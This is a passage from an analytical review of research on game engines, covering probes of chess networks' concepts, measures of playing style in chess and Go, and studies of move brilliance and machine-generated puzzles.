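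They took positions that illustrate six strategic concepts from the Strategic Test Suite, a standard collection for chess programs. They also assembled 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each concept, and had players rated above 2200 label them. The table gives the accuracy of their best probe, a sparse vector much like those of Schut and colleagues. For both columns, they trained the probe on standard chess.

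| Concept | Tested on standard chess | Tested on Chess960 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a, b or c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% | 6.8 |
| Advancing the f, g or h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% | 8.8 |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% | 4.3 |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 11.2 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% | 7.1 |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% | 11.1 |

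Lomasov and colleagues describe the fall as 10 to 20 per cent, but it ranges from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points across the three kinds of probe they tried. They conclude that the network relies on memorized patterns rather than an understanding of the concepts. They also report that its play drops to nearly amateur level in Chess960, which is consistent with this conclusion.

The probe results are weaker evidence for memorization than the paper suggests. Accuracy stayed above 70 per cent for every concept in the table, so much of what the probes had learned carried over to Chess960. Some of the drop in accuracy may also come from the probes rather than the network. A probe trained on standard chess can pick up confounders specific to standard chess and will then do worse on Chess960, even if the network represents the concept equally well in both.

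Training and testing the probes on Chess960 alone should have avoided that problem, but average accuracy fell slightly further, from 73.9 to 72.0 per cent. Lomasov and colleagues think Chess960 positions may be harder for the network to interpret. The dataset may also have been too small, since 240 positions are very few for fitting a probe to a layer with 1,024 numbers for each part of its input. Their most flexible probe was also the least accurate, which is common when a model has too little data.

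The paper also compares layers 2, 5, 10 and 15. One of the simpler probes was 70 to 85 per cent accurate in layers 2 and 5, but 50 to 65 per cent accurate by layer 15. The paper describes this as a drift from human-like to "alien" representations.

The early accuracy may simply come from the board itself, since the early layers are close to the raw input and several of these concepts depend heavily on where the pawns are. A probe of the raw input would show how much of it does, but the main results include neither that comparison nor one with a random network. McGrath and colleagues found the same fall in later layers for threats and imbalance in AlphaZero, and thought the network might have used the information and then discarded it. The network probed here outputs an estimate of how good one particular move is, so its last layers don't need to keep all the information behind that estimate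 in a readable form.

### Features tied to squares in Maia-3

Another approach is to let training find the features and have people name them afterwards. Monroe and colleagues did this for an earlier version of Maia-3, using a substitute model like the one Lin's team built for Leela. They trained it on two of the middle layers, which had looked easiest to interpret in early tests, and obtained 8,192 features.

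Maia-3 processes the board as 64 separate squares, so each feature is active on particular squares. This makes some features much easier to interpret. Positions that activate the same feature may seem to have nothing in common until the active square is marked. For one feature, that square holds an enemy knight pinned by a bishop in each position. Other features mark a square where a knight could give check, or an enemy king in danger of checkmate on its back rank. Some are much more mundane, such as one for an empty square next to a rook in the corner.

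Monroe and colleagues annotated the first features in each layer, which is close to a random sample because the order is arbitrary. They describe 38 features, and label six as not interpretable and a seventh as only partly interpretable. They named each feature by looking at the positions that activated it most strongly, so the name may not fit positions that activate it more weakly. One feature already needs two unrelated descriptions, a rook in the corner or a possible move by a central pawn.

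Finding human concepts in Maia-3 is also less surprising than finding them in AlphaZero, because Maia-3 learned from human games. Monroe and colleagues call their results preliminary, and they didn't alter any of these features to see whether the predicted moves changed.

### What would count as an explanation

An explanation of a preference should predict the preference in new positions, and changing whether the concept applies should change the preference. For example, a network might give a knight move a high prior because the knight would reach an outpost, a square from which enemy pawns can't drive it away. To test this explanation, researchers could collect new pairs of positions that are as alike as possible, except that an enemy pawn can attack the square in only one of them. If the explanation is right, the move's prior should be lower in that position, and the explanation should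 predict roughly by how much.

Researchers could then weaken the outpost direction inside the network without changing the board. The knight move's prior should fall by a similar amount, while the priors of unrelated moves should stay in the same proportion to one another. Changing a random direction by the same amount should have little effect. If the prediction about new positions holds but the internal change doesn't lower the prior, the preference probably depends on something that usually accompanies outposts. If the prior falls as expected but the prediction fails, the direction affects the preference but researchers have mislabeled it.

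Lin's team came close to this standard in a position where Leela's network ranked a mate-in-one as its second choice. Removing the g2 pawn had almost the same effect on the mating move's prior as removing only the feature that detects the pawn, which is good evidence that the preference depended on it. But the features linked to the team's proposed chess reasons had little effect, so the preference remained mostly unexplained in chess terms.

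## Do engines have a playing style, and how can it be measured?

A program's preferences may form a pattern across many positions, even when nobody can explain any one of them. Chess players call such a pattern a style in a person, and they often describe engines the same way. AlphaZero, for example, has a reputation for attacking. To judge whether it deserves that reputation, we first need to know what style is, and some of the best players have denied that style exists.

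### Style and the best move

*Mixture of Masters* (Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anatoly Karpov, world champion from 1975 to 1985, as saying "Style? I have no style!" On this view, a strong player looks for the best move, and style is the particular way a player misses it, so it should fade as players improve. Garry Kasparov, who took the title from Karpov, joked that Karpov's style was to accept only positions without risks or doubts. Karpov did admit that he sought clear positional play and avoided tactical complications.

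There is often no single best move, which is a problem for Karpov's view. With perfect play every position is a win, a draw or a loss, so a move can have only three true values, and several moves often share the best one. If 12 moves keep the draw, two perfect players could consistently choose different ones. Style can also appear in the kinds of mistakes a player makes, though blundering more often is just weaker play. For example, two players may both be rated 1500, but one loses by attacking too early and the other by defending too passively.

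Playing style is a recurrent pattern of choice among moves that differences in strength do not explain. It can therefore appear only when several moves have nearly equal value or when a player makes a consistent kind of error. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (Lin, 2025) goes further and treats playstyle as a reflection of an agent's beliefs, values and intentions. The first definition, which is based on behaviour alone, is easier to test on an engine and leaves open whether the engine has anything like beliefs.

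Most experts seem to disagree with Karpov. Frisoni and colleagues surveyed 50 people at and after a university tournament in Bologna in September 2025, including players from all 18 teams, arbiters and independent experts. Ninety-two per cent said style exists as a recurrent pattern of preferences, when the alternative was that only the search for the best move matters. Eighty per cent agreed that professionals are recognizable from their moves, and 61 per cent thought that a modern elite grandmaster still has a dominant style.

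Respondents found it harder to say which style each grandmaster has. When they assigned ten leading grandmasters to categories such as "attacking" or "positional", they largely agreed on only four of the ten. On average, 19 per cent of the answers for each grandmaster were "don't know".

The wording of the questions may have raised some of these figures. Frisoni and colleagues say they left the accuracy of earlier machine-learning studies out of the question about recognizing players to avoid influencing the answers. But they did write in the introduction to that question that such studies suggest players have "fingerprints".

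Seventy per cent of the respondents also thought that style would lose its meaning if someone solved chess. That would follow only if each position had only one correct move, but the solved endgame positions in tablebases often have several.

### Identifying chess players from their moves

If players have recurring patterns of choice, a program should be able to tell who played a set of games. In *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) call this task behavioural stylometry and adapt a method for recognizing speakers by their voices to perform it.

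Their network takes as input the board before and after each of a player's moves, and combines the moves from one game into a list of 512 numbers, the game vector. The average of a player's game vectors is the player vector. The program compares two vectors by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

The network learns from batches of 20 games by each of 40 players. For every game it calculates a score s for each player, which is the cosine similarity between the game and that player's average, scaled by two learned constants. Training reduces

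L = −s(true player) + log Σ exp(s)

where the sum runs over all the players in the batch. Suppose there are only three players, with scores of 3, 1 and 0. If the player with 3 played the game, L is 0.17. If the player with 1 did, L is 2.17. Training therefore pulls a player's games together and pushes different players' games apart.

The network trained on 63.7 million blitz games by 16,181 amateurs on Lichess. In the test, it had 100 reference games from each player and had to identify who played another 100. It matched each unidentified set to the candidate with the most similar player vector. The table compares this method with a simple baseline that records only five moves from each game.

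| Players to identify | Candidates | Moves used | Network | Five-move baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 578 amateurs | 2,844 | After the first 15 | 86.0% | 24.4% |
| The same amateurs | 2,844 | Whole game | 97.9% | 92.9% |
| 408 top-ranked players | 2,157 | After the first 15 | 30.8% | 3.9% |

None of these players' games were in the training data. Random guessing would be right less than 0.05 per cent of the time.

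The second row shows why the openings have to go. Five memorized moves are enough to identify most amateurs, and few people would call that a style. Strength doesn't explain the results, because the network was right 92.6 per cent of the time when the test included only players with ratings close to 1900. (A smaller group is easier to sort, so this doesn't mean that equal ratings help.)

The opening still influences the player vectors after the first 15 moves are removed. The vectors grouped players by their favourite first move, although the network was not given that move. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues split a player's games with White by whether they began with the king's pawn or the queen's pawn, the vectors for the two sets were on average as far apart as those of two different players. An opening creates a pawn structure that can last for most of the game, and the network may recognize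 that structure as much as the player's choices within it.

The drop to 31 per cent for top-ranked players is partly due to their absence from the training data. But a version trained only on high-ranked players did no better, at 27 per cent. Strong players seem harder to tell apart, as one would expect from Karpov's view, although that version also had far fewer players to learn from.

The method could treat engines as players, but an engine with fixed settings may repeat the same game move for move. A program could then identify it perfectly without measuring style. A fair test would start the engines from many different positions and leave out repeated games.

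### Comparing choices in similar positions

Playstyle distance deals with the opening problem more directly, at least in principle, by comparing players only in the kinds of positions both have faced. *Perceptual Similarity for Measuring Decision-Making Style and Policy Diversity in Games* (Lin, Chiu and Wu, 2024) refined the measure and tested it on Go.

First, a neural network sorts positions into a fixed number of kinds. Next, the program finds the kinds that occur in both players' games. For each of these it works out how often each player chose each move, measures the distance D between the two distributions, and averages the results:

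d(A, B) = ½ E_B[D] + ½ E_A[D]

E_A and E_B are averages over A's and B's positions respectively, including only positions of the kinds they share. If A and B always choose the same moves in these positions, the distance is zero, however much their other positions differ.

One of the versions in the paper replaces distance with overlap. Suppose that in one kind of position A invades 70 per cent of the time and defends 30 per cent, while B invades 40 per cent and defends 60 per cent. Their overlap is

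√(0.7 × 0.4) + √(0.3 × 0.6) = 0.95

A value of 1 would mean that the players made identical choices, and 0 would mean that they never chose the same move. Another version also counts how many kinds of position the players share. If their games contain 50 kinds between them, and they share 10 with an average overlap of 0.95, the similarity falls to 10 × 0.95 / 50 = 0.19. This version treats reaching different positions as part of style, so the players' openings affect the score again.

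The Go test had 200 players from 1 to 9 dan (the dan grades run from strong amateur upwards), with 100 reference games and 100 test games each. The sorting network had trained on 45,000 other games that were not labelled by player. The overlap version identified 95.5 per cent of the players from the first ten moves of each game and 97.0 per cent from whole games.

So the opening contained nearly all the information the measure needed. Its accuracy on whole games doesn't show that it detects style later in the game either, because the finest sorting of positions is so detailed that positions from different games probably match almost only in the opening. The coarsest sorting has just 65,536 kinds of position, and its accuracy with the original distance fell from 97.0 per cent on the first ten moves to 50.0 per cent on whole games, apparently because it grouped different positions together.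 The published results include no test with the opening removed and no control for rank, and both would be needed before calling the other differences style.

Identification also depends on the number of games. With one reference game and one test game per player, none of the versions identified more than about 3 per cent of players, so a single striking game is very weak evidence of style by these measures.

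### Pattern counts and expert ratings

Identifying a player doesn't tell us what the player's style is like. In *On Move Pattern Trends in a Large Go Games Corpus*, Baudiš and Moudřík (2012) tried to connect measurements with the words Go players use to describe style. They described each move by the stones around it and by features such as whether it captured something or answered the previous move nearby. They counted how often each professional played the 500 most common patterns.

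Three strong players rated the professionals' styles from 1 to 10 on territoriality, orthodoxy, aggression and thickness. Territoriality is the tendency to take secure areas early rather than build a large framework in the centre, and thickness is roughly how solid a player's groups are.

Baudiš and Moudřík used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the professionals' pattern counts varied most. Ignoring the sign, the direction with the most variation had a correlation of 0.53 with territoriality and 0.55 with thickness. A correlation of 0.53 accounts for only 28 per cent of the variation, although they say that this direction corresponds very well to territoriality. The next two directions each had a correlation of 0.63 with the years in which the professionals were active, higher than with any aspect of style. A program that seems to have learned to recognize adventurous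 players may therefore partly be recognizing the period in which they played.

The paper's best method for predicting the ratings had a mean squared error of 3.96, a typical error of about two points. The paper compares this with random guessing, which scored 11.78. Giving every player the average rating is a harder baseline to beat. Judging by the ratings in the paper, it would score about 5, so the patterns improved the prediction only modestly, and hardly at all for orthodoxy.

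Pattern counts also clearly reflect playing strength. In a separate set of games by players from beginner to 4 dan, the strongest direction in these counts had a correlation of 0.98 with rank. Any comparison of style between players at different levels would therefore need to allow for strength.

### Networks trained on single grandmasters

The survey by Frisoni and colleagues was background to an experiment in copying individual styles. They trained a separate network on the games of each of ten leading grandmasters, including Magnus Carlsen, Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura. All ten networks started as copies of one small language model that had learned chess from written game records. During the extra training, only the grandmaster's own moves counted towards the loss.

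If the networks had learned individual styles, each should predict its own grandmaster's moves better than the other networks do. On games kept out of training, they usually did, but only slightly. A network's first choice matched its own grandmaster's move in 45 to 50 per cent of positions. The lead over the average of the other nine networks was 3.9 percentage points for Anish Giri, 1.3 for Carlsen and 0.3 for Alireza Firouzja, and it averaged 1.7 points across all ten.

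Frisoni and colleagues say that every network beat the others' average on its own grandmaster's games, but their figures show that Maxime Vachier-Lagrave's network scored 46.49 per cent on his games, while the others averaged 46.61. His collection was by far the smallest, at about 1,200 games, so his network may have had too little to learn from.

A tiny difference per move can still be reliable over many games. Nine of the ten networks gave the highest probabilities to their own grandmaster's moves. The difference was largest in the opening but persisted into the endgame, which the team takes as evidence of real strategic preferences. That conclusion is a little too strong, because McIlroy-Young found that openings leave traces long after the first moves.

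Frisoni and colleagues also trained a classifier on pictures of the board, using 1,000 games per grandmaster. It ranked the right grandmaster in its top five in 80 per cent of cases and in its top three in 68 per cent. With ten candidates, random guessing would give 50 and 30 per cent. They considered the classifier too unreliable to use in their main analysis.

A network can copy a player's habits without matching the player's strength. The grandmasters' average rating was about 2,800, but the networks trained to imitate them scored only 58 to 66 per cent against Stockfish's weakest setting, which is rated at about 1,320. Illegal moves, which lost the game at once, account for part of this weakness.

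Finally, the team joined five of the networks into one, with a router that chooses which two to use at each step. The combined network scored about 70 per cent against the same opponent. It also beat versions in which the five networks had trained on a random mixture of the grandmasters' games, and its router made much clearer choices. This is good evidence that each grandmaster's games share features that a random mixture lacks, but those features could include openings and opponents as well as style.

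### AlphaZero's reputation

The fullest account of an engine's style is *Game Changer* (2019), by the grandmaster Matthew Sadler and the women's international master Natasha Regan. DeepMind gave them access to AlphaZero's games, most of them against Stockfish 8. They describe a program that gives up material to gain time, open lines or weaken the opponent's king, and that values the mobility of its pieces highly. One characteristic plan is to advance a rook's pawn up the edge of the board towards the enemy king.

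Kasparov wrote in *Science* in 2018 that AlphaZero's dynamic play resembled his own. He also suggested that its style "reflects the truth", because the program had taught itself instead of inheriting its programmers' prejudices. If he meant that such play is simply best, by Karpov's reasoning it isn't a style. One way to test this would be to check whether other equally strong engines sacrifice as often in the same positions.

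The games that made AlphaZero famous can't settle whether it has a playing style. Its opponent, Stockfish 8, may have overrated material, giving AlphaZero more chances to sacrifice than another engine would have. Annotators also tend to choose striking games, and such a selection will make almost any strong engine look bold. The themes that Sadler and Regan identify are good hypotheses, which could be tested by counting AlphaZero's sacrifices and rook's-pawn advances against several opponents.

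The searchless transformer of Ruoss and colleagues has a similar reputation. The team asked players of national master level and above to examine its Lichess games. They found its play aggressive and enterprising, and said it often sacrificed material for long-term gains and tended to make the wing-pawn advances associated with AlphaZero. They also said it tended to play moves that set opponents difficult problems, even when those moves were not objectively correct. In one game it made a piece sacrifice that was unsound according to Stockfish, and the opponent made a mistake six moves later.

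The masters thought the transformer had an attacking style unlike Stockfish's, which is surprising because it learned only from Stockfish's evaluations. The difference must come from what training did not reproduce, including the search that Stockfish uses in a normal game.

Random error alone could produce some of this boldness. The program plays the move with the highest predicted value, and its predictions are probably less accurate in complicated positions. Suppose three quiet moves and three sharp moves are all worth exactly 50 per cent, and each prediction is as likely to be too high as too low, with a typical error of 1 percentage point for the quiet moves and 5 for the sharp ones. A sharp move will have the highest prediction about four times out of five, because the overestimates for sharp moves are usually larger. Nobody seems to have checked whether this happens in the transformer,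 but it would be a clear case of style as a consistent kind of error.

### Prior, value head or search settings?

AlphaZero and Leela add search to a neural network, so their style could come from the priors, the value head or the search settings. The prior should matter most when the moves are nearly equal in value, because the visit distribution then stays close to the prior.

Suppose an attacking move has a prior of 0.7 and the only other legal move, a quiet one, has 0.3. If their values are equal, the formula for visit shares gives the attack 70 per cent however long the search runs. If the quiet move is better by 0.02, with KataGo's constant of 1.1, the attack still gets 57 per cent after 800 visits, and the program plays it. After 10,000 visits its share falls to 31 per cent. A preference in the prior can last indefinitely between equal moves, but a long enough search will override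 it if the value head rates the other move even slightly higher.

The value head can also be biased, because it estimates results in self-play rather than under perfect play. If the program handles attacks unusually well, its value head may rate attacking positions too high. Training on the resulting searches can then shift the priors toward attacking moves.

A researcher could separate these influences by starting with several hundred positions in which a long search by a third engine rates an attacking move and a quiet move almost equally. The researcher would then take two Leela networks that seem to differ in style and run the search four times on each position, once with each combination of one network's priors and one network's values. If the share of attacking moves changes when the priors change but not when the values do, the style lies mainly in the priors. The opposite result would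 suggest that it lies mainly in the value head.

The researcher would then keep the same network and change one search setting at a time, such as the exploration constant, the policy temperature or the value assumed for an unvisited move. Each change could also make the program stronger or weaker, and a difference in strength might look like a difference in style. The researcher should therefore adjust the number of visits until the versions score about evenly against each other.

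### Making an engine play differently

Leela's contempt setting changes its style without changing the network. In chess programming, contempt means assuming that the opponent is weaker, which makes an early draw less attractive. The user tells Leela how large a rating advantage to assume, and the program adjusts the value head's probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss before the search uses them, leaving the move priors unchanged.

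The effect is greatest in unclear positions. The figures below are invented to illustrate it, and each value is the probability of a win minus the probability of a loss.

| Move | Win / draw / loss, equal opponent | Value | Win / draw / loss, weaker opponent | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid | 10% / 85% / 5% | +0.05 | 12% / 84% / 4% | +0.08 |
| Sharp | 30% / 42% / 28% | +0.02 | 43% / 39% / 18% | +0.25 |

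The solid move is slightly better against an equal opponent, but the sharp move is much better against a weaker one because it gives the opponent more chances to go wrong. The same network could look cautious in one match and adventurous in the next, so any description of Leela's style should include its settings and its opponents.

Leela's volunteers have trained special networks for games in which it starts without a knight, a rook or the queen. An ordinary value head is little help in choosing a move when the queen is missing, because it rates every resulting position as lost. But some of these positions are much harder than others for a human to win. To have a chance, a special network has to avoid exchanges and keep the position complicated. A move that is worse under perfect play may be the right choice against a human.

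Contempt and odds play change an engine's choices to suit the opponent. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) instead trained a group of AlphaZero players to differ from one another. The players share one network, and an extra input specifies which player's moves it should produce. Training rewards the players for behaving differently as well as for winning. Without the reward for winning, they could become different simply by playing badly.

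The resulting players differed in the kinds of game they played and specialized in different openings. As a group they solved twice as many of the hardest puzzles as ordinary AlphaZero. They also did better than a less varied group, so the improvement did not come only from having more chances to find a solution. Choosing the most suitable player for each opening added about 50 Elo points. This variety would not have helped if ordinary AlphaZero had already found the only good way to play each position.

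## Is a sense of beauty a guide to good moves?

Chess and Go players call two nearly opposite kinds of move beautiful. The first kind looks right at once. A Go player may choose a move because it makes "good shape", and a chess player may choose one because it brings the pieces into harmony, so that they protect one another and control the same squares. The second kind looks wrong but turns out to win, such as a queen sacrifice that forces mate, and tournaments give brilliancy prizes for such moves. In a program like AlphaZero, a move of the first kind would have a high prior, while a brilliant move would have a low prior and a high value after search.

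Only the sense of shape could help to prune a search, because it works before any calculation. Most moves that look wrong are wrong, and finding a brilliant exception takes the search that pruning is meant to avoid.

According to the philosopher James Rachels, chess players before the French master Philidor (1726–1795) looked only for "sparkling combinations" that would force a quick mate. Philidor looked for deeper principles, such as the importance of pawns.

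### Good shape in Go

The empty triangle, the standard example of bad shape, is three stones of one colour in an L with the point inside the corner left empty. A player captures stones in Go by filling every empty point next to them. In the open, three stones in a straight line have eight such points and three in an L have only seven, so the L is slightly weaker. Experienced players see the shape as ugly without counting the points, and they rarely consider it, although it is occasionally the only move that saves a group.

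In the 1990s Chen Zhixing, a retired chemistry professor, wrote Handtalk, one of the strongest Go programs of its day. *Computational Aesthetics and Chess as an Art Form* (Iqbal and Yaacole, 2005) reports that Chen thought computers would play Go well only once they could understand its beauty and "visual magic". AlphaGo's policy network later came fairly close to such an understanding without any concept of beauty. Strong players avoid bad shape unless they have a reason for it, so a network that predicts their moves well should avoid it too.

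It is unclear how much of that network's accuracy came from shape, because it also had to learn openings, captures and standard replies. Iqbal and Yaacole found very little literature on beauty in Go, and even less on what that beauty consists of.

### Beauty as a chess heuristic

Chess has a longer record of attempts to say what players find beautiful. In 1977 Stuart Margulies showed expert players pairs of positions and asked them which solution was more beautiful. Iqbal and Yaacob list the eight principles he derived from their choices. A beautiful solution successfully violates a heuristic (a rule of thumb such as "don't give up your queen"). It uses the weakest piece that will work, and all of that piece's power. Critical pieces carry more aesthetic weight, and one powerful piece is better than several minor ones. A beautiful solution also uses themes rather than bland stereotypes. The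 last principle is that neither strangeness nor difficulty makes a solution beautiful.

A program could check some of these before searching, such as whether a pawn or a queen is moving, and how far. But it would have to search to find out whether a move *successfully* violates a heuristic, because a queen sacrifice that forces mate breaks the same rule as one that merely loses the queen.

The philosophical debate has the same problem. P. N. Humble argued in 1993 that chess is at least a minor art form, and that its principles of beauty are essentially elements of effective play. C. P. Ravilious replied that beauty is most common in composed problems, not in competitive games. Iqbal and Yaacole think the two agree on the main point, that beautiful play is effective but effective play need not be beautiful. This rule holds largely because players don't call a sacrifice beautiful if it fails,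 so it is weak evidence that beauty can guide them to good moves. Harold Osborne's "intellectual beauty" (1964), which Iqbal and Yaacole compare to the beauty of mathematical equations, also seems to depend on understanding the idea first.

Ben Walls tried using beauty as a heuristic in *Beautiful Mates* (1997) by building principles of beauty into a chess program. Iqbal and Yaacole report that, under certain conditions, this helped the program find the best move faster. They were a little disappointed that Walls had used beauty to make a program play better rather than to recognize beautiful positions.

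Sacrifices work much more often in mating attacks than elsewhere, so a program that favours beautiful sacrifices is more likely to save time there than in a quiet middlegame. The result also predates policy networks. A modern learned prior may already include whatever is useful in these principles, so a fair test today would have to show that adding them to the prior improves the search.

### Predicting which moves people call brilliant

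In *Predicting User Perception of Move Brilliance in Chess*, Zaidi and Guerzhoy (2024) studied the other kind of beauty. They collected the 624 most popular "studies" on Lichess, which are collections of games and positions that users annotate. Users had given 820 moves in these studies two exclamation marks, the usual sign for a brilliant move. For comparison, the researchers also took 1,637 moves with one exclamation mark, which marks a good move, and 4,518 with other annotations that didn't mark them as bad.

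For most of these moves, they ran ten searches from the position before the move, five with Leela's network and five with a version of Maia that imitates players rated about 1900. The five searches with each network covered 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 positions. They then described each search tree with 398 numbers, including the estimated chance of winning, the number of visits, how many moves looked better or worse than the current position, and how wide the tree was at each level.

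In searches of only 10 positions, the brilliant moves tended to have lower estimated winning chances than the other moves. Their estimates rose as the searches grew and overtook those of the other moves, as one would expect of moves that look bad at first but turn out to be good. Maia's estimates for the brilliant moves started very low and stayed well below Leela's even in the longest searches.

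The table shows how well several classifiers distinguished brilliant moves from other moves. Guessing would score 50 per cent, because the measure gives the two groups equal weight.

| Information used | Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Winning chances, longest searches only | Logistic regression | 61% |
| Winning chances, all five lengths | Logistic regression | 68% |
| All the numbers from all ten trees | Logistic regression | 74% |
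| All the numbers from all ten trees | Neural network | 79% |

So the strength of a move is a fairly weak guide to whether people will call it brilliant. Of the 18 points between the first and last rows, seven came from adding information about how the estimate changed as the search grew, six from adding the rest of the description of the trees, and five from using a more flexible classifier on the same information.

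The classifier would be much less reliable as an automatic annotator. It recognized 71 per cent of the brilliant moves and wrongly accepted 15 per cent of the others. If half of all moves were brilliant, 83 per cent of its picks would be correct, the figure Zaidi and Guerzhoy give. In their full collection, only about 12 per cent of the moves were brilliant, so about 39 per cent of its picks would be correct. If one move in a hundred were brilliant, about 5 per cent would be.

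Zaidi and Guerzhoy also tested whether a move seems more brilliant when a weaker player would miss it. In all the Maia trees, they set the winning estimate after the move to −1, a certain loss, and reran the classifier. Its brilliance score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by an average of 0.026.

This supports the idea, but the effect is small. Even such an extreme change would raise a score of 0.50 only to 0.53, and the effect varied so much from move to move that some scores probably fell. In the data, −1 was also the filler value for trees that didn't contain the move. The classifier may therefore have treated the change as a sign that Maia's search had missed the move, not that it had evaluated the move as losing.

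The annotators were anonymous, and Zaidi and Guerzhoy acknowledge that experts might judge brilliance differently. Lichess also lets people run an engine while they annotate, so some of the exclamation marks may reflect the engine's evaluation as much as the annotator's own opinion of the move.

### AlphaGo's move 37

The most famous machine move of this kind was AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol, on 10 March 2016. It was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it down towards the edge. Lee's stones were on the fourth line, so AlphaGo's went on the fifth. According to the web page *AlphaGo vs. Lee Sedol*, players traditionally disliked this because they considered a stone on the fifth line too high to fight for territory and too low to build influence.

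The blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (2017) reports that commentators were shocked by the move at first and then used words like "beautiful" and "creative". Lee spent 15 minutes on his reply. A player quoted by Google Arts & Culture said the move went against all conventional teaching and called it "a moment of inspiration". AlphaGo won the game, which may have improved the move's reputation.

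The same player said that, by AlphaGo's own calculations, there was a one in ten thousand chance of a player selecting the move. This is best read as the chance that a strong human player would choose it, because the first AlphaGo's prior was a prediction of what such players would do. People often repeat it as if it were the chance that AlphaGo would play the move or that the move would work. *AlphaGo vs. Lee Sedol* claims that the probability was one in ten thousand "under any human model", but the figure comes from one network, and a network trained on other players could have given a different one. The training games contain too little information to estimate precisely how likely a move is when almost nobody plays it, so "almost never" is probably the safest reading.

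In the earlier two-move example, a move with such a low prior would get its first visit only after about a million visits. If the favourite were worth 0.01 instead of 0.2, as it might be in a balanced position early in the game, that number would fall to about 16,000. AlphaGo's actual settings and values were different, so these figures show only that a long search can reach such a move.

AlphaGo's value network, which had learned from games the program played against itself, must then have rated the positions that followed highly. So although AlphaGo had learned from people a strong preference against the move, the value network's ratings, combined with look-ahead, outweighed it.

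Lee played a similar move in the fourth game, the only one AlphaGo lost. AlphaGo reportedly also gave his move 78 a probability of one in ten thousand. Go players admired that move too, and AlphaGo played badly after it, perhaps because its search had hardly examined it.

### Generating puzzles with surprising solutions

Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, trained a network at Google DeepMind to invent positions with surprising solutions. To do this they needed a measure of surprise that a computer could calculate. They compared Stockfish's evaluations after short and long searches, treating the short search as a stand-in for intuition. They considered many such statistics, and the final score used only two:

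score = 0.8 × critical point − 0.1 × (material captured / 9)

The critical point measures how far Stockfish has to search before it settles on the solution. Material is counted in the usual piece values, so capturing a queen lowers the score by 0.1. This makes sense as a measure of surprise, since players usually consider taking a queen first.

The team chose the weights using 84 positions, many from chess books, that people had sorted into surprising and unsurprising. They then tested the score on 41 others. Its average precision was 0.74, where 1 would mean it ranked every surprising position above every unsurprising one. Adding statistics from AlphaZero's search made no real difference (0.736). The team picked the final version partly by its result on these 41 positions, so 0.74 may be a little too high.

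The generator, a transformer, first learned from Lichess puzzles. The team then rewarded it for producing positions with a high enough surprise score and only one good solution, meaning that the best move's winning chance exceeded the second-best move's by at least 0.5. The share of its positions that met both conditions rose from 0.22 per cent to 2.5 per cent with this training, slightly above the 2.1 per cent for Lichess puzzles.

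Only 0.03 per cent of positions from ordinary Lichess games met both conditions, and 0.71 per cent had a high enough surprise score. These figures depend on the team's thresholds, but with figures this low, a program would probably gain little from a general rule of trying ugly moves first.

Puzzles could also score well for the wrong reasons. In early versions the network repeated a single high-scoring puzzle or put too many pieces on the board, and the team added rules against both. Some positions scored well because the defender could give a series of meaningless checks. These checks push the solution deeper into Stockfish's search, but a human solver would find them tedious rather than surprising. Margulies's experts had made a similar distinction between difficulty and beauty.

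Eight strong players, rated 2000 to 2400 on Lichess, then scored ten puzzles from each of four sources on a scale from 0 to 3. All 40 puzzles had passed the computer's tests. People had chosen the "booklet" puzzles from the highest-scoring computer-generated candidates.

| Source | Creativity | Fun | Counter-intuitiveness | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booklet, chosen by people | 2.48 | 2.56 | 2.12 | 2.59 |
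| Chess books | 2.39 | 2.22 | 2.05 | 2.74 |
| Generated, chosen by computer | 2.10 | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.28 |
| Lichess | 1.70 | 1.49 | 1.70 | 2.53 |

Feng and colleagues' claim that experts found their puzzles more creative than those in books holds only for the booklet of puzzles selected by people. Even there, the lead of 0.09 in creativity is well within the spread of the ratings. Without human selection, the generated puzzles scored below the book puzzles on every measure in the table. Human taste therefore accounts for a good part of the booklet's success.

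Three well-known chess authors also reviewed the booklet: Amatzia Avni, an international master for chess compositions, and the grandmasters Jonathan Levitt and Matthew Sadler, whose book on AlphaZero came up in the previous section. Veeriah, Barbero and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating In Silico Creativity* that the three rarely chose the same favourites.

All three admired a puzzle in which White gives check by moving a rook to g6, leaving both white rooks open to capture. After Black takes one, White retreats the queen from a7 to a1, in the far corner, instead of recapturing or giving another check. Black takes the second rook, and the queen then moves up the long diagonal to f6 with an attack that Black can't stop. Sadler found the retreat very engine-like and hard for people to spot, because it requires seeing the whole board at once.

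The reviewers also found some positions trivial or unrealistic, and thought the collection lacked the depth of traditional endgame studies. Levitt wrote that the endgame compositions were not yet good enough to win prizes. The reviewers' praise is encouraging but not fully independent, because the project took its ideas about creativity partly from books by two of the three, Avni and Levitt, and used the same books for examples and for the comparison puzzles.

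Judges in this field often disagree. *A computer program to identify beauty in problems and studies* (Iqbal, 2012) described a program that evaluates beauty in three-move mates and endgame studies. But *How Relevant Are Chess Composition Conventions?*, also by Iqbal, compared such computed scores with human judges' scores for 145 three-move mates and found no positive correlation. The judges' scores didn't correlate with one another either. People may agree fairly well on whether a move is surprising, which would explain the success of Zaidi and Guerzhoy's classifier. But they may agree much less on which of several good problems is the most beautiful.

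### Does the engine have taste?

One view is that people find some engine moves beautiful but the engines themselves have no sense of beauty. AlphaGo played move 37 because its search rated the move highly, and it would have played an ordinary move if the search had rated that one higher. Nothing in its training rewarded beauty. Kasparov, by contrast, once said he wanted to beat everyone but to do it "in style", an aim beyond winning.

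On this view, whether a move is brilliant also depends on the observer. Move 37 surprised people because they would almost never have considered it. If a program were trained further on its own searches, such moves could become routine for it while still surprising human players.

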